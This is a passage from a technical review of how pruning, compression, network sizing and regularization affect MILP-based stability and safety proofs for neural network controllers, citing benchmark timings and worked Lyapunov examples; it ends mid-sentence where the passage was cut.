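Pruning reduced accuracy most in small networks. Before pruning, the average error on Peaks was between 0.9 and 1.9 per cent for the smallest networks and between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent for the largest. Removing 99 per cent of the weights raised the error of the smallest deep, narrow networks by up to 70 percentage points. Milder weight pruning slightly improved some small networks. On the plant, the solver finished within seconds for many large pruned networks with an error below 1 per cent.

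This pattern is a reason for caution about pruning controllers. The smallest networks in the benchmark have about 10,000 parameters, while the pendulum controller of Dai and colleagues has only 15, judging by the layer sizes they give. The closed-loop MILP is also deep and narrow, because it chains several small networks. In the benchmark, deep, narrow networks gained the most speed from pruning but also lost the most accuracy.

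### What pruning does to a certified controller

A stability proof applies to one set of weights. Pruning changes the controller's commands and therefore the system's next states, so the solver has to check the new closed loop.

Even a tiny change from pruning can break the proof at the equilibrium, where the decrease condition has no slack. In the system x⁺ = 1.2x + u from the previous section, the controller u = −0.5x gives a next state of 0.7x and an equilibrium at 0. If pruning adds 0.03 to every command, the next state becomes 0.7x + 0.03 and the equilibrium moves to 0.1. With V = |x|, V then rises from 0 to 0.03 at x = 0, which violates the decrease condition.

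Deleting first-layer weights can't cause such an offset if the state is measured from the equilibrium, because these weights multiply zero there. Deleting a later weight or a whole neuron can. The remedy is to re-centre the output:

π(x) = N(x) − N(x*) + u*

Here N is the pruned network and u* is the command that holds the system at x*. N(x*) has to be recomputed after pruning, because the old value would leave the offset in place. The Lyapunov function of Dai and colleagues also subtracts φ(x*), so that value has to be recomputed when its network φ is pruned.

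Re-centring keeps the equilibrium in place but doesn't make it stable. If pruning reduced the controller's gain from 0.5 to 0.15, the next state would be 1.05x, and the system would drift away from zero.

The matrix R in the 1-norm term of V must keep full column rank, so leaving it unpruned is safest. Pruning the dynamics network changes the model that the proof is about, so its predictions need to be compared with the real equations again.

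### Rarely visited states

As the previous section showed, the 10 per cent rule can delete a neuron that is active only at the start of a trajectory. Stability may depend on that neuron. Suppose a system is pushed outwards more strongly above 1.5:

x⁺ = 1.1x + 3·max(0, x − 1.5) + u

The controller u = −0.6x − 3·max(0, x − 1.5) cancels the extra push, so the next state is always 0.5x. V = |x| halves at every step on the region from −2 to 2.

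If the training data consist of 50-step trajectories that start evenly across the region, one trajectory in eight starts above 1.5 and activates the neuron, but only in the first step. The neuron is therefore active in 0.25 per cent of the samples, so the 10 per cent rule deletes it. Without it, the system goes from 2 to 2.5 and keeps moving away, as it does from every start above 1.8. These starts make up 5 per cent of the region, so 20 random simulations would miss all of them 36 per cent of the time. A MILP solver would find the violation and return x = 2 as the worst counterexample.

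### A safe order of steps

The following order avoids relying on an outdated proof or outdated bounds:

1. Prune the controller and the Lyapunov network, and update the values subtracted at the equilibrium. Keep a copy of any certified original.
2. Fine-tune both networks with a loss that penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions, holding the deleted weights at zero. Ordinary fine-tuning only restores performance on the training data.
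3. Recompute all pre-activation bounds, including those for the Lyapunov network at the next state, which depend on the controller.
4. Solve the positivity and decrease problems. If the solver finds a counterexample, add it to the training set and return to step 2.

If the counterexamples persist, the trainer may have to restore some neurons. Pruning early in the train-and-verify loop saves more time than pruning at the end, because every later round then has a smaller MILP. It also avoids proving the stability of a large controller that will then be replaced.

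Counterexamples carry over from a pruned network to the original more easily than proofs do. In a second experiment with larger changes to the images, Cacciola and colleagues found that every misclassified image the solver found for a pruned network also fooled the unpruned one. The solver took 8 to 130 seconds to find such an image for the pruned six-layer networks, but found none in half an hour for the unpruned ones. Someone training a controller could search for violations in a pruned copy and test each one on the original by computing a single step. If the search found nothing, the original would still need its own proof.

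### Exact compression

Exact compression needs no new proof because it keeps the network's output the same over a stated set of inputs. In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) delete neurons that are provably always off and merge some that are provably always on. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, neurons with inputs x₁ + 2, x₂ + 2 and x₁ + x₂ + 3 are all always on. The third neuron's output equals the sum of the other two minus 1, so the trainer can delete it and adjust the next layer's weights and biases to compensate. If a whole layer is always on, the trainer can absorb it into the next one.

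A sample can show that a neuron is unstable but can't prove that it is stable. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) first run the training data through the network and set aside every neuron that is sometimes on and sometimes off. A MILP solver then looks for inputs that put the remaining neurons into states not yet seen, and any neuron that switches is also set aside. When no such input exists, all the neurons that remain are stable. On photo classifiers, this was typically 183 times faster than the earlier method.

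The 2020 experiments also show how L1 regularization affects stability over one large box, the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A neuron had to be stable for every image in the box, as a controller neuron has to be for every state. In digit classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, exact compression removed no neurons when training used no L1 penalty. With a mild penalty, it removed about 19 neurons from the first layer and 11 from the second, and accuracy rose slightly, from 98.00 to 98.14 per cent. With a penalty five times as strong, it removed 37 and 25, but accuracy fell to 97.14 per cent.

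Exact compression may still save the verifier little time. A neuron whose bounds already fix its sign has no binary variable, so removing it only makes the linear programs smaller. Compression removes binary variables only if it proves the stability of neurons that the verifier's looser bounds left undecided.

The set of inputs also has to match the proof. The controller and the first copy of the Lyapunov network take inputs from the verified region, while the second copy takes the states the system can reach from that region in one step. The two copies don't need the same neurons, so a trainer can compress each one over its own set of states.

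## How small can the networks be before control suffers?

Dai and colleagues kept their proofs feasible by training small networks from the start, rather than pruning larger ones after training. Their controllers had 4 to 24 neurons and did well in simulation, but the network that models the machine turned out to be too small.

Better solvers are unlikely to remove the need for small networks. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that verifying piecewise-affine neural Lyapunov functions is co-NP-complete, and so as hard as verifying ReLU networks in general.

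### Training times at small width

Dai and colleagues timed both their training methods on small regions. The training-set method collects counterexamples and trains on them, while the min-max method lowers the worst violation directly.

| System | State variables | Training-set method, small region | Min-max method, small region | Larger region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 s | 224 s | within 3 hours |
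| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 s | 1,005 s | 1 day |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | no result after 5 days | 65.7 hours | – |

These times cover whole training runs, in which the solver checks the Lyapunov conditions many times, so a single proof takes less time. Most are averages over ten runs, but the 3D quadrotor average covers only three. The 948-second average leaves out two runs that timed out after six hours. If they were among the ten, counting them at six hours each would raise the average to about 85 minutes, and the min-max method would be clearly faster on the 2D quadrotor.

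The min-max method took about 1,050 times as long on the 3D quadrotor as on the pendulum, although the worst-case number of cases is about 10²⁹ times as large.

Besides solving time, overfitting may have contributed to the training-set method's failure on the 3D quadrotor. Dai and colleagues suspect that the method removes violations at the collected states but creates new ones elsewhere. A few counterexamples can cover a space with two dimensions but not one with twelve. On the 2D quadrotor, the loss fluctuated wildly with this method and fell steadily with the min-max method. Dai and colleagues call the comparison between the two methods inconclusive.

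### What a controller with ten neurons can do

The 2D quadrotor's controller has ten hidden neurons and, judging by its layer sizes, 80 weights and biases. A linear LQR controller for the same machine has 12 gains, one for each pair of a state variable (six) and a rotor thrust (two).

Dai and colleagues simulated the neural controller and the LQR from 10,000 random starting states, using the original equations of motion. Both reached the hovering position from 8,078 of them. Only the neural controller succeeded from another 1,918, and both failed from the remaining four.

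Probably only about half of these starting states lie in the verified box, because the sampling box was up to 20 per cent wider in five of the six state variables. The certified region of attraction is smaller still. Most of the neural controller's advantage has therefore been observed only in simulation, not proved.

The LQR is also a weak baseline because its design ignores the limits on thrust. Where it failed, it commanded more thrust than the rotors could give, and with higher limits it could stabilise many of those states. The test shows that ten neurons are enough to beat such a controller. A larger network might do better still, but Dai and colleagues report only one controller size per machine. They also report only whether the quadrotor arrives, not how quickly it does so or how much energy it uses.

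The pendulum's controller swings the pendulum up and balances it with only four neurons. Some other systems need a controller that no ReLU network can provide, whatever its size. A unicycle, for example, needs one that is not locally Lipschitz, meaning that its command can change arbitrarily fast between neighbouring states.

### The dynamics network was too small

For the 3D quadrotor, the dynamics network predicts 12 state variables from the current 12 and the four thrusts, using two layers of ten neurons. Its mean squared error was about 10⁻⁴, compared with about 10⁻⁶ for the other machines. Dai and colleagues write that a lower error would have required a network too large for their solver. Doubling both layers would add 20 binary variables and multiply the worst-case number of cases by about a million. They don't report the error at other widths, so readers can't tell from their results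 how much more accurate the larger network would be.

When they simulated the quadrotor with the dynamics network, the Lyapunov function V fell at every step, as the proof guarantees. With the original equations, V sometimes rose, although the quadrotor always reached the hovering position eventually. They point out that the same can happen when engineers design an LQR for a linear approximation of the quadrotor and then use it to fly the nonlinear one.

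A bound on the model's error would show how much of the proof carries over to the real equations. Suppose the predicted next state is never off by more than e, and V changes by at most L times the distance between two states. The decrease condition for the model then gives, for the real system,

V(real next state) ≤ (1 − ε₂)V(x) + L·e

V is certain to fall only where V(x) is greater than L·e/ε₂. Below that level V may rise, but not past it. Therefore, if the set where V is at most L·e/ε₂ is smaller than the certified region, the real system approaches that set and may keep moving around inside it.

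With L = 1 and ε₂ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 guarantees a decrease only where V is above 0.1, and an error of 0.001 guarantees it where V is above 0.01. These errors are the square roots of mean squared errors of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. But the guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere in the region, which could be much greater than the average.

The guarantee can extend to the equilibrium x* if the error shrinks quickly enough near it. Dai and colleagues construct the dynamics network so that it predicts the equilibrium exactly. V then falls everywhere if the error elsewhere is at most κ times the distance from x*, V is at least c times that distance, and Lκ is less than ε₂c. This might be why the quadrotor still converged, but Dai and colleagues didn't compute such a bound.

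Researchers still use small networks to model dynamics. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which verifiers must certify a neural controller for the 2D quadrotor, with a shallow ReLU network in place of the equations of motion. Here too, a proof would cover only the network model.

### Copying a controller with a known tolerance

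For some systems, engineers already have a controller that is stable but too slow to run. Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every time step to plan several steps ahead, then applies only the first command of the plan. Schwan and colleagues train a small network to copy such a controller and use a MILP to find the largest difference between the network's command and the controller's at any state.

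A bound on the difference between the network's commands and the original controller's can prove stability if the original tolerates errors of that size. Suppose the original still brings the system into a small set around the equilibrium when its commands are off by up to 0.1. A network whose commands always stay within 0.1 of the original's will do the same, and a linear controller then takes over inside that set.

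One test used a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage, and a command between 0 and 1. The network had two layers of 50 neurons and was trained on 5,000 examples. Its largest error was 0.073, within the tolerance of 0.1, so the proof succeeded.

The system can still be stable with a larger error. In another test on the converter, Schwan and colleagues replaced one layer of the network with a small optimisation problem in three variables. The largest error was 0.24, but checking the Lyapunov decrease directly proved stability. This proof applied to a smaller region than the one where the original MPC works, and they could only bound that region from inside and outside. The direct check also required a nonconvex MIQP instead of a MILP.

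Solving time rose roughly exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. For networks with one to six layers of 10 to 100 neurons, Schwan and colleagues plot times from about one second to about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours). The MPC controller also needs one binary variable for each of its inequality constraints, for a total of 38 with a ten-step planning horizon and 68 with a twenty-step horizon.

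Schwan and colleagues measured how error depends on network size on a different system, a double integrator, which behaves like a mass pushed along a line. The networks had one to four layers of 1 to 30 neurons. With commands limited to between −1 and 1, the largest error ranged from about 1 for the worst networks to below 0.17 for large enough ones. Direct verification succeeded even for some very small networks but failed for single-layer networks with 8 to 12 neurons, a failure they attribute to randomness in training. If a small network fails, retraining it from different random weights is therefore worth trying before adding neurons.

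The times and errors come from different systems, so they don't show how much an extra minute of solving improves accuracy. Schwan and colleagues nevertheless recommend deep networks, arguing that depth adds more expressive power than width. But Sosnin and Tsay's six-layer controllers took much longer to verify than single-layer ones of the same size, so a deep network is the better choice only if it can control the system equally well with far fewer neurons.

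### Getting a larger region from the same number of neurons

Structure can also help a small network. Wang and colleagues build V as a sum of functions, each of which depends only on the state's component along one fixed direction. Each function is zero on one side of the equilibrium and increases piecewise linearly on the other. With enough directions, V increases along every ray from the equilibrium, so it is positive without a separate proof.

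They compared this network with an ordinary Lyapunov network of the kind Dai and colleagues use. Both networks had roughly 20 to 28 ReLUs, and the controllers had the same structure.

| System | Ordinary network (min) | Structured network (min) | Region search (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 97.2 | 24.3 | 250.0 |
| Vehicle following a circle | 45.1 | 4.8 | 32.4 |
| Three-variable test system | 21.4 | 10.1 | 76.9 |
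| Cart with a pole to balance | 74.8 | 57.2 | 69.3 |

The structured network cut training time by 24 to 89 per cent, although it did not consistently have fewer ReLUs. Wang and colleagues attribute the faster training to the smaller set of functions to search. Skipping the positivity problem probably helps too.

The last column gives the time for a second method, which trains the networks to enlarge the region of attraction. It finds the smallest l for which V(x) is at most l times the largest absolute coordinate of x − x*. The set where V ≤ r then contains every state whose coordinates are all within r/l of the equilibrium's. With r = 3, lowering l from 2 to 1.5 extends this box from 1.5 to 2 on each side of the equilibrium. Each training step lowers l in a direction that, to first order, doesn't increase the Lyapunov violation.

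The regions grew on all four systems, but Wang and colleagues show them only in plots, without volumes. For the pendulum, they deliberately started from a small set, so the growth during the search overstates the gain over ordinary training. Part of the final set lay outside the verified box, so they had to cut it back to the largest set that fit inside it.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the region without changing the networks. Once the solver has verified a box, they check successive rings around it. This takes more solving time but no extra neurons, so it makes sense to try it before concluding that a network is too small.

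### Training a small network or shrinking a large one

Small networks can be hard to train because they have few spare neurons to compensate for poor initial weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that joint training from random weights often fails to converge, so they first train the controller to copy an LQR. Wang and colleagues also start both networks from the LQR solution. Even a tiny network can start this way, because one always-active neuron can represent the linear law for one command exactly and requires no binary variable.

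Wayment and colleagues point out that if the network is too small, most methods have to start again with a larger one. Their method adds linear terms to V instead. They also describe earlier work that adds neurons where the Lyapunov conditions fail, and warn that a neuron added to fix one part of the region can change the network elsewhere.

Growing a network has an advantage over pruning it. Adding a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero doesn't change the network's output, so any existing proof still holds. The solver has to check the system again only after training makes those weights nonzero. If the larger network isn't usable, the smaller one is still certified.

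Starting with a large network may make it easier to find a good controller. The main drawback is solving time, since the min-max method has to solve a MILP before every update. This matters less if training looks for counterexamples by gradient steps, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do, and calls the solver only at the end of a training stage. One could then train a large network, prune it, and give the solver only the pruned one.

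A small network could also be trained to copy a large one. It is better to treat the copy as a new controller and verify it with its own Lyapunov function. Measuring the largest difference between the two networks with a MILP would be a mistake, because the MILP would contain the binary variables of both.

I would start with a small network for machines like the pendulum, where a training run on a small region takes seconds and dozens of attempts are practical. For the 3D quadrotor, where each attempt takes days, it seems better to train a large network without the solver and then shrink it. I am judging from the running times, because none of these experiments compares the two approaches at the same final size.

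### Dividing a fixed budget of neurons

The three networks need different numbers of binary variables per neuron, and they fail in different ways when they are too small.

| Network | Binary variables per neuron | Effect of too few neurons | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | 1 | The proof describes an inaccurate model | Compare predictions with the real equations |
| Controller | 1 | Some states get a poor command | Another allowed command would satisfy the decrease condition |
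| Lyapunov | 2, or 1 in the last hidden layer without the redundant variables | No proof, or a small region | No allowed command satisfies the decrease condition |

It makes sense to size the dynamics network first, because an engineer can measure its error before running the solver. The engineer can fit networks of several widths, test each on held-out states, and keep the smallest one whose largest error is acceptable.

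The counterexamples can help the engineer divide the remaining neurons between the controller and V. At a counterexample x, the engineer can search all allowed commands u for the one that minimizes V(f(x, u)). This is a small problem because the state is fixed. If that command satisfies the decrease condition, the controller's output at x is at fault. If it doesn't, V has the wrong shape there, and no controller could satisfy the condition at x. One such counterexample may only mean that training needs more time, but if the same failure returns after several attempts, the network at fault probably needs more neurons.

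In the 3D quadrotor design of Dai and colleagues, removing eight neurons from the first layer of the Lyapunov network would free 16 binary variables. The two dynamics layers could then have 18 neurons each instead of ten, keeping the total at 148 binary variables. The dynamics model would probably be more accurate, but the smaller Lyapunov network might certify a smaller region or none.

The best division of neurons also depends on what the engineer knows about the machine. The power converter of Schwan and colleagues has a linear model, so it needs no dynamics network, and the planning cost of the original MPC can serve as the Lyapunov function. All 100 hidden neurons could then go to the controller. For a nonlinear machine with known equations, bounds like those of Wu and colleagues can replace the dynamics network and free its neurons for the other networks.

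## What has been measured on controllers and their certificates?

The most direct experiment would add the RS loss when training a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then time the MILP proof with and without it. Several differently worded arXiv searches on 4 December 2026 found no such study, although one may exist elsewhere. The closest experiments, none of which uses a MILP, regularize a safety certificate, copy a controller into a smoother network, or train a controller and a Lyapunov function on the verifier's bounds.

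### Certificates: a penalty on the pieces of a barrier function

A barrier function b proves safety instead of stability. It is negative at every unsafe state, so the states with b(x) ≥ 0 form a safe set. If at every point on the set's boundary, where b = 0, some allowed command keeps the system from leaving, then a system that starts in the set can stay there forever without having to converge to an equilibrium.

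If b is a ReLU network, it consists of affine pieces, one for each pattern of neurons that are on and off. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, list every piece that the boundary crosses and check each one, along with the places where pieces meet. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) also works piece by piece. Fewer pieces mean less work, so Zhang and colleagues add a penalty that makes the on/off patterns along the boundary more alike:

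1. Select the training states where |b(x)| is below a threshold, and group them into clusters.
2. At each of these states, replace each neuron's on/off status with s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), where z is the neuron's input. This is close to 1 if the neuron is clearly on and close to 0 if it is clearly off.
3. Compare every pair of states in a cluster and average the squared differences between their lists of s values.

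Zhang and colleagues use k = 4. A neuron with inputs of 0.5 and −0.5 at two states then has s values of 0.88 and 0.12. This adds 0.58 to the squared difference, and the slope of that term with respect to each input has magnitude 0.64. With inputs of 5 and −5, the slope is only about 2 × 10⁻⁸, so this penalty saturates much as the RS loss does. A larger k approximates the on/off pattern more closely, but with k = 8 only one of three training runs succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to exploding gradients.

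The penalty was tested on a drone avoiding a tree trunk (three state variables) and a spacecraft approaching a target (six). The table compares training without the penalty to training with the strongest penalty. Coverage is the share of the safe region that the barrier function certifies, relative to the share certified without the penalty.

| System | Layers × neurons | Boundary pieces, no penalty | Boundary pieces, strongest penalty | Relative coverage |
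|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 × 8 | 26 | 13.3 | 1.006 |
| Drone | 2 × 16 | 116 | 98 | 1.055 |
| Drone | 4 × 8 | 40 | 13 | 0.937 |
| Drone | 4 × 16 | 156 | 64 | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft | 2 × 8 | 2,868 | 418 | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 4 × 8 | 6,371 | 627 | 1 |
| Spacecraft | 2 × 16 | timed out | 13,930 | – |

The penalty removed up to 90 per cent of the pieces, although the weakest penalty Zhang and colleagues tried slightly increased the number in two of the drone networks. They conclude that the penalty doesn't compromise coverage. This is true of most of their results, but coverage fell by 6 per cent for one drone network.

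The paper doesn't report how long verification takes with and without the penalty, apart from the timeout in the last row. Its published times compare its verifier with others, but they allow a rough estimate of the penalty's effect. A 4 × 8 spacecraft network with 4,918 pieces took 60.1 seconds, or about 12 milliseconds per piece. At that rate, 6,371 pieces would take 78 seconds and 627 would take 8, so the penalty would make verification about ten times faster.

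A MILP might gain much less. The penalty compares states only within a cluster, so a neuron that is on throughout one cluster and off throughout another does not increase the penalty but still needs a binary variable. A boundary with 627 pieces has at least ten of the network's 32 neurons switching along it, because nine can produce at most 512 patterns. A Lyapunov decrease condition also has to hold throughout the region, but the penalty does not cover neurons that switch away from the boundary.

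The results also provide little evidence about neural controllers, because the controller here isn't a network. At each moment it solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one it would otherwise give. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the penalty changes those commands.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes the proof part of the training. The loss covers whole sets of states, and the certificate is valid by construction once training converges. Most benchmarks needed a few passes over the training data, whereas FOSSIL often needed many train-and-verify cycles of up to 1,000 passes each. Because the whole procedure differs, this comparison can't show whether the resulting networks would be easier for another verifier to check.

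Using ReLU networks at all may reduce the certified region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses tanh, a smooth activation function that a MILP can't represent exactly, because tanh consistently gave the largest sets in which a controller can keep the system.

### Controllers: smoother copies and decision trees

*Cocktail* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest timing comparison for a controller alone. It combines two existing controllers, using reinforcement learning to decide how much weight each one gets in each state. It then distills the combination into a single network by training the network to copy it.

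One copy of the network, called plain, is trained only to match the commands. The other, called robust, also has an L2 penalty on its weights, and in a random share of updates it must give the right command for a state altered to increase its error. Both additions tend to lower the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the command can change with the state. Each entry below gives the plain copy's value first, then the robust copy's.

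| Measure | Oscillator | Three-variable system | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 20.5 → 7.6 | 12.1 → 7.1 | 126.1 → 72.5 |
| Verification | about 11 hours → 32 minutes | crashed → finished within minutes | not reported |
| Starts that stay safe (%) | 98.4 → 98.8 | 97.6 → 99.0 | 99.0 → 98.6 |
| Control effort | 94.6 → 86.2 | 12.3 → 11.8 | 29.0 → 27.7 |

For the oscillator, the verifier computed a set of states that the system never leaves. It did so about 20 times faster for the robust copy than for the plain one, and the set was larger. For the three-variable system, it computed the states reachable within 15 steps, but the plain copy caused a memory fault after 12. In simulations from 500 random starts, the robust copies used 4 to 9 per cent less control effort than the plain copies, but on the cart-pole, two more starts became unsafe with the robust copy.

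The treatment sped up verification with almost no loss of control performance, but it's hard to say what this means for a MILP. The verifier approximates the network with polynomials, and a steeper network needs more complicated polynomials or more subdivisions of the state space. A MILP solver is instead sensitive to unstable neurons and loose bounds. Smaller weights narrow the bounds, which should help, but a first-layer neuron with zero bias switches at the equilibrium however small its weights are. Wang, Huang and colleagues also changed two things at once and don't report network sizes or results from repeated training runs.

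Other researchers replace the network with a different kind of model. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a decision tree to copy a neural controller learned by reinforcement learning. They proved that their tree stabilises a cart-pole, and it performed as well as the original network. *MoËT* (2019) combines several trees. On the cart-pole, verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight, and the number of trees affected verification time more than their depth did. These times compare tree policies of different sizes, so they don't measure how much time a tree saves over the network it copies.

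A proof for an approximate copy of a controller applies only to the copy, so the copy has to run the machine. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this by converting the network into an exactly equivalent tree, so the verifier checks the tree and the machine can keep running the network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) instead speeds up the computation of reachable states by using a smaller network with a guarantee linking it to the original controller.

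Work on sparse networks built for verification has mostly used classifiers. *VNN* (2023), for example, makes a trained classifier sparse one layer at a time while keeping its classifications of a validation set unchanged. A controller has no labels to preserve, so the method would need a limit on how much each command can change. The sparse controller would still need re-centring and a new proof.

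### Joint training on the verifier's bounds

In the study closest to the missing RS experiment, *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Shi, Li and colleagues train the controller and the Lyapunov function together. They minimise an upper bound on the Lyapunov violation instead of the violation at individual states.

The bound comes from the same technique as the verifier, α,β-CROWN. It encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones and combines these into a bound that holds for a box of states. If the bound is at most zero, the box is verified. If not, the verifier cuts the box in two and checks each half. It needs no binary variables because it splits boxes of states rather than neurons.

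Training starts with boxes that cover the region and splits those that fail. For the 2D quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. At the end of training, 95.6 per cent passed without further splitting, and the verifier settled the rest. The verifier can start from the boxes left over from training, so it does not repeat the same splits.

Yang and colleagues trained the baseline networks on counterexamples, using the same architectures. In the two rows marked "sensors only", the controller doesn't receive the full state and has to estimate it, so the proof must also cover the estimation errors. Total time includes training and the faster verification that starts from the training boxes.

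| System | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, certified training | Same, starting from training boxes | Total time, before → after | Growth in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 8.9 → 1.7 min | 2.1× |
| Pendulum, sensors only | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 8.8 → 11.9 min | 2.0× |
| Path tracking | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 13.1 → 3.4 min | 1.1× |
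| 2D quadrotor | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 1.24 → 1.51 h | 16× |
| 2D quadrotor, sensors only | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 9.02 → 2.8 h | 164× |

Shi and colleagues report an 80-fold speedup in verification for the 2D quadrotor. Verification was about 27 times faster when the verifier started from scratch, and using the training boxes made it another three times faster. But training took 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes, so the total time for training and verification rose by about a fifth. On the sensors-only quadrotor, the new networks took longer than the old ones to verify from scratch, and were faster to verify only with the training boxes.

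The certified regions grew in every case, so the speedups don't come from certifying smaller regions. Their widths grew much less than their volumes, though. A region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide in each direction, and one with 164 times the volume in eight dimensions is about 1.9 times as wide.

This is good evidence that training on bounds can make a closed loop easier to verify. It fits Tsay's finding that tightening a relaxation can help even if few neurons become stable. However, Shi and colleagues report neither the number of unstable neurons nor the control cost. Their training also includes a term that enlarges the region, and they tuned its target for each system, so the bounds may not explain all of the improvement.

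### What a fair comparison needs

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the literature on verifying such policies fragmented. They classify methods by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers one step or many, and how strong it is. A time for a one-step Lyapunov proof can't be compared with a time for a 15-step reachability proof, so a fair test has to use one kind of proof and change only the treatment. It should hold the following fixed:

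- **The region and the model of the machine.** A smaller box leaves fewer neurons unstable, whatever the training method.
- **The decay rate ε₂ and the scale of V.** If the next state is 0.7x and V = |x|, the decrease condition has a margin of (0.3 − ε₂)|x|. At ε₂ = 0.01 the margin is 0.29|x|, which can absorb a loose relaxation. At ε₂ = 0.29 it is only 0.01|x|.
- **The solver and its settings.** These include the hardware, the method for computing bounds, the tolerance and the time limit.
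- **The architecture, the tuning effort and the random seeds.** When Zhang and colleagues trained barrier functions with counterexamples, 12 of 24 runs produced a network that passed verification, so one run per treatment proves little.

The baselines should also include a smaller network. If a penalty leaves six of a controller's 24 neurons unstable, a six-neuron controller trained without the penalty might control the machine just as well and be just as easy to verify.

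The results should list unstable neurons separately for the controller, the dynamics network and each copy of the Lyapunov network. The solver's log is a useful check on the total. *Verification of Neural Networks* reports, based on Gurobi's logs, that classifiers with pruned neurons had fewer than a quarter as many integer variables as those with pruned weights.

Verification times for proofs and for counterexamples also need to be reported separately. Liu and colleagues found that one adversarially trained classifier had a shorter average verification time than their own because the verifier quickly found violations in it. A bad controller could look easy to verify for the same reason.

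A study should report the total training time, the certified region of attraction and the control cost from the same starting states. Wang, Huang and colleagues instead average the control effort over each controller's own safe starts, so a controller's average omits any difficult start from which it fails. The effect is small in their tests because nearly all starts were safe.

The table applies these requirements to the three main studies.

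| Requirement | Zhang and colleagues | Wang, Huang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification time with and without treatment | One timeout only | Yes | Yes |
| Same certified region | Nearly, in most cases | No, larger with treatment | No, larger with treatment |
| Unstable neurons | No, counts boundary pieces | No | No |
| Total time including training | No | No | Yes |
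| Control cost | No | Yes | No |

The missing experiment could start from the quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Its networks come from the training method of Shi and colleagues, and ReLU is their only nonlinearity, which suits a MILP. The experiment would retrain the networks with and without the RS loss and run the same verifier on both versions, whereas the competition compares verifiers on fixed networks. The benchmark's properties cover only random rings of states where V lies between two positive values, so a full stability proof would also have to cover the states around the equilibrium.

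### Why classifier speedups may not carry over

*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines a neuron as stable only relative to the inputs that a specification covers. The RS loss's speedups on classifiers were measured over small boxes around single images, and fewer neurons may be stable over a controller's whole region.

Classifier results are also averages over many independent proofs. If the solver runs out of time on one image in a hundred, the proofs for the other 99 are still valid, but if it runs out of time on one part of a controller's region, the proof for the whole region is incomplete. A treatment that speeds up only the easy cases can therefore improve a classifier's average but leave a controller without a certificate.

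Some parts of a controller's region are hard to verify, and this may also be difficult to fix by training. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, the verifier had to divide the state space most finely where the barrier function or the safety condition was close to zero, while a coarse division was enough elsewhere. A Lyapunov proof always has such a place at the equilibrium, where the decrease condition has no margin.

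A classifier is also a single network, whereas most of the binary variables in Dai and colleagues' designs come from outside the controller.

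## Can proofs be sped up without changing the networks?

Yes, a faster way of finding counterexamples cut training on a pendulum from over 300 seconds to about 8, and several newer verifiers don't use a MILP. Most of these methods also work better if fewer neurons switch between active and inactive, so they complement regularizers and pruning.

### Finding counterexamples without the solver

In most training rounds, the networks still violate a Lyapunov condition somewhere, and any violation is enough for the next update. Wu and colleagues use projected gradient descent to look for violations. They pick random states, move each one a small step in the direction that increases the violation, clip it to the region, and repeat. They run the MILP only after a set number of updates and permanently add any counterexamples it finds to the training set.

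A gradient search can miss a counterexample that exists, so the MILP is still needed for the final proof. The table gives the average time for whole training runs and the share of runs that ended in a proof. The last column uses dReal, a solver for nonlinear inequalities, instead of the MILP.

| System | State variables | Gradient search and MILP | MILP alone | Gradient search and dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
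| Pendulum | 2 | 8.1 s (100%) | over 300 s (80%) | 6.0 s (100%) |
| Path tracking | 2 | 9.8–14 s (100%) | over 550 s (10%) | 421–600 s (0–60%) |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.9 h (100%) | – | no proof in 2 h |

The ranges for path tracking cover two starting controllers. No cart-pole run with the MILP took more than 1.6 hours. The pendulum is an easy test because its motor can exert about eight times gravity's maximum torque, so the controller never has to swing the pendulum up in stages. Even dReal was fast enough on it. The MILP was clearly better than dReal on the other two systems.

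Gradient search has no binary variables, so stable neurons would hardly affect it. It also reduces the number of rounds in which the solver runs, so a regularizer can save less solver time. But the final proof is as hard as before, and stable neurons and sparse weights still help with it as much.

### Splitting the region into cells

Wu and colleagues also divide the region into cells and solve a separate MILP for each, mainly so they can replace the equations of motion with linear bounds.

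The simplest bounds start from the value of f at one corner of the cell and assume that it changes as fast as its Lipschitz constant λ allows:

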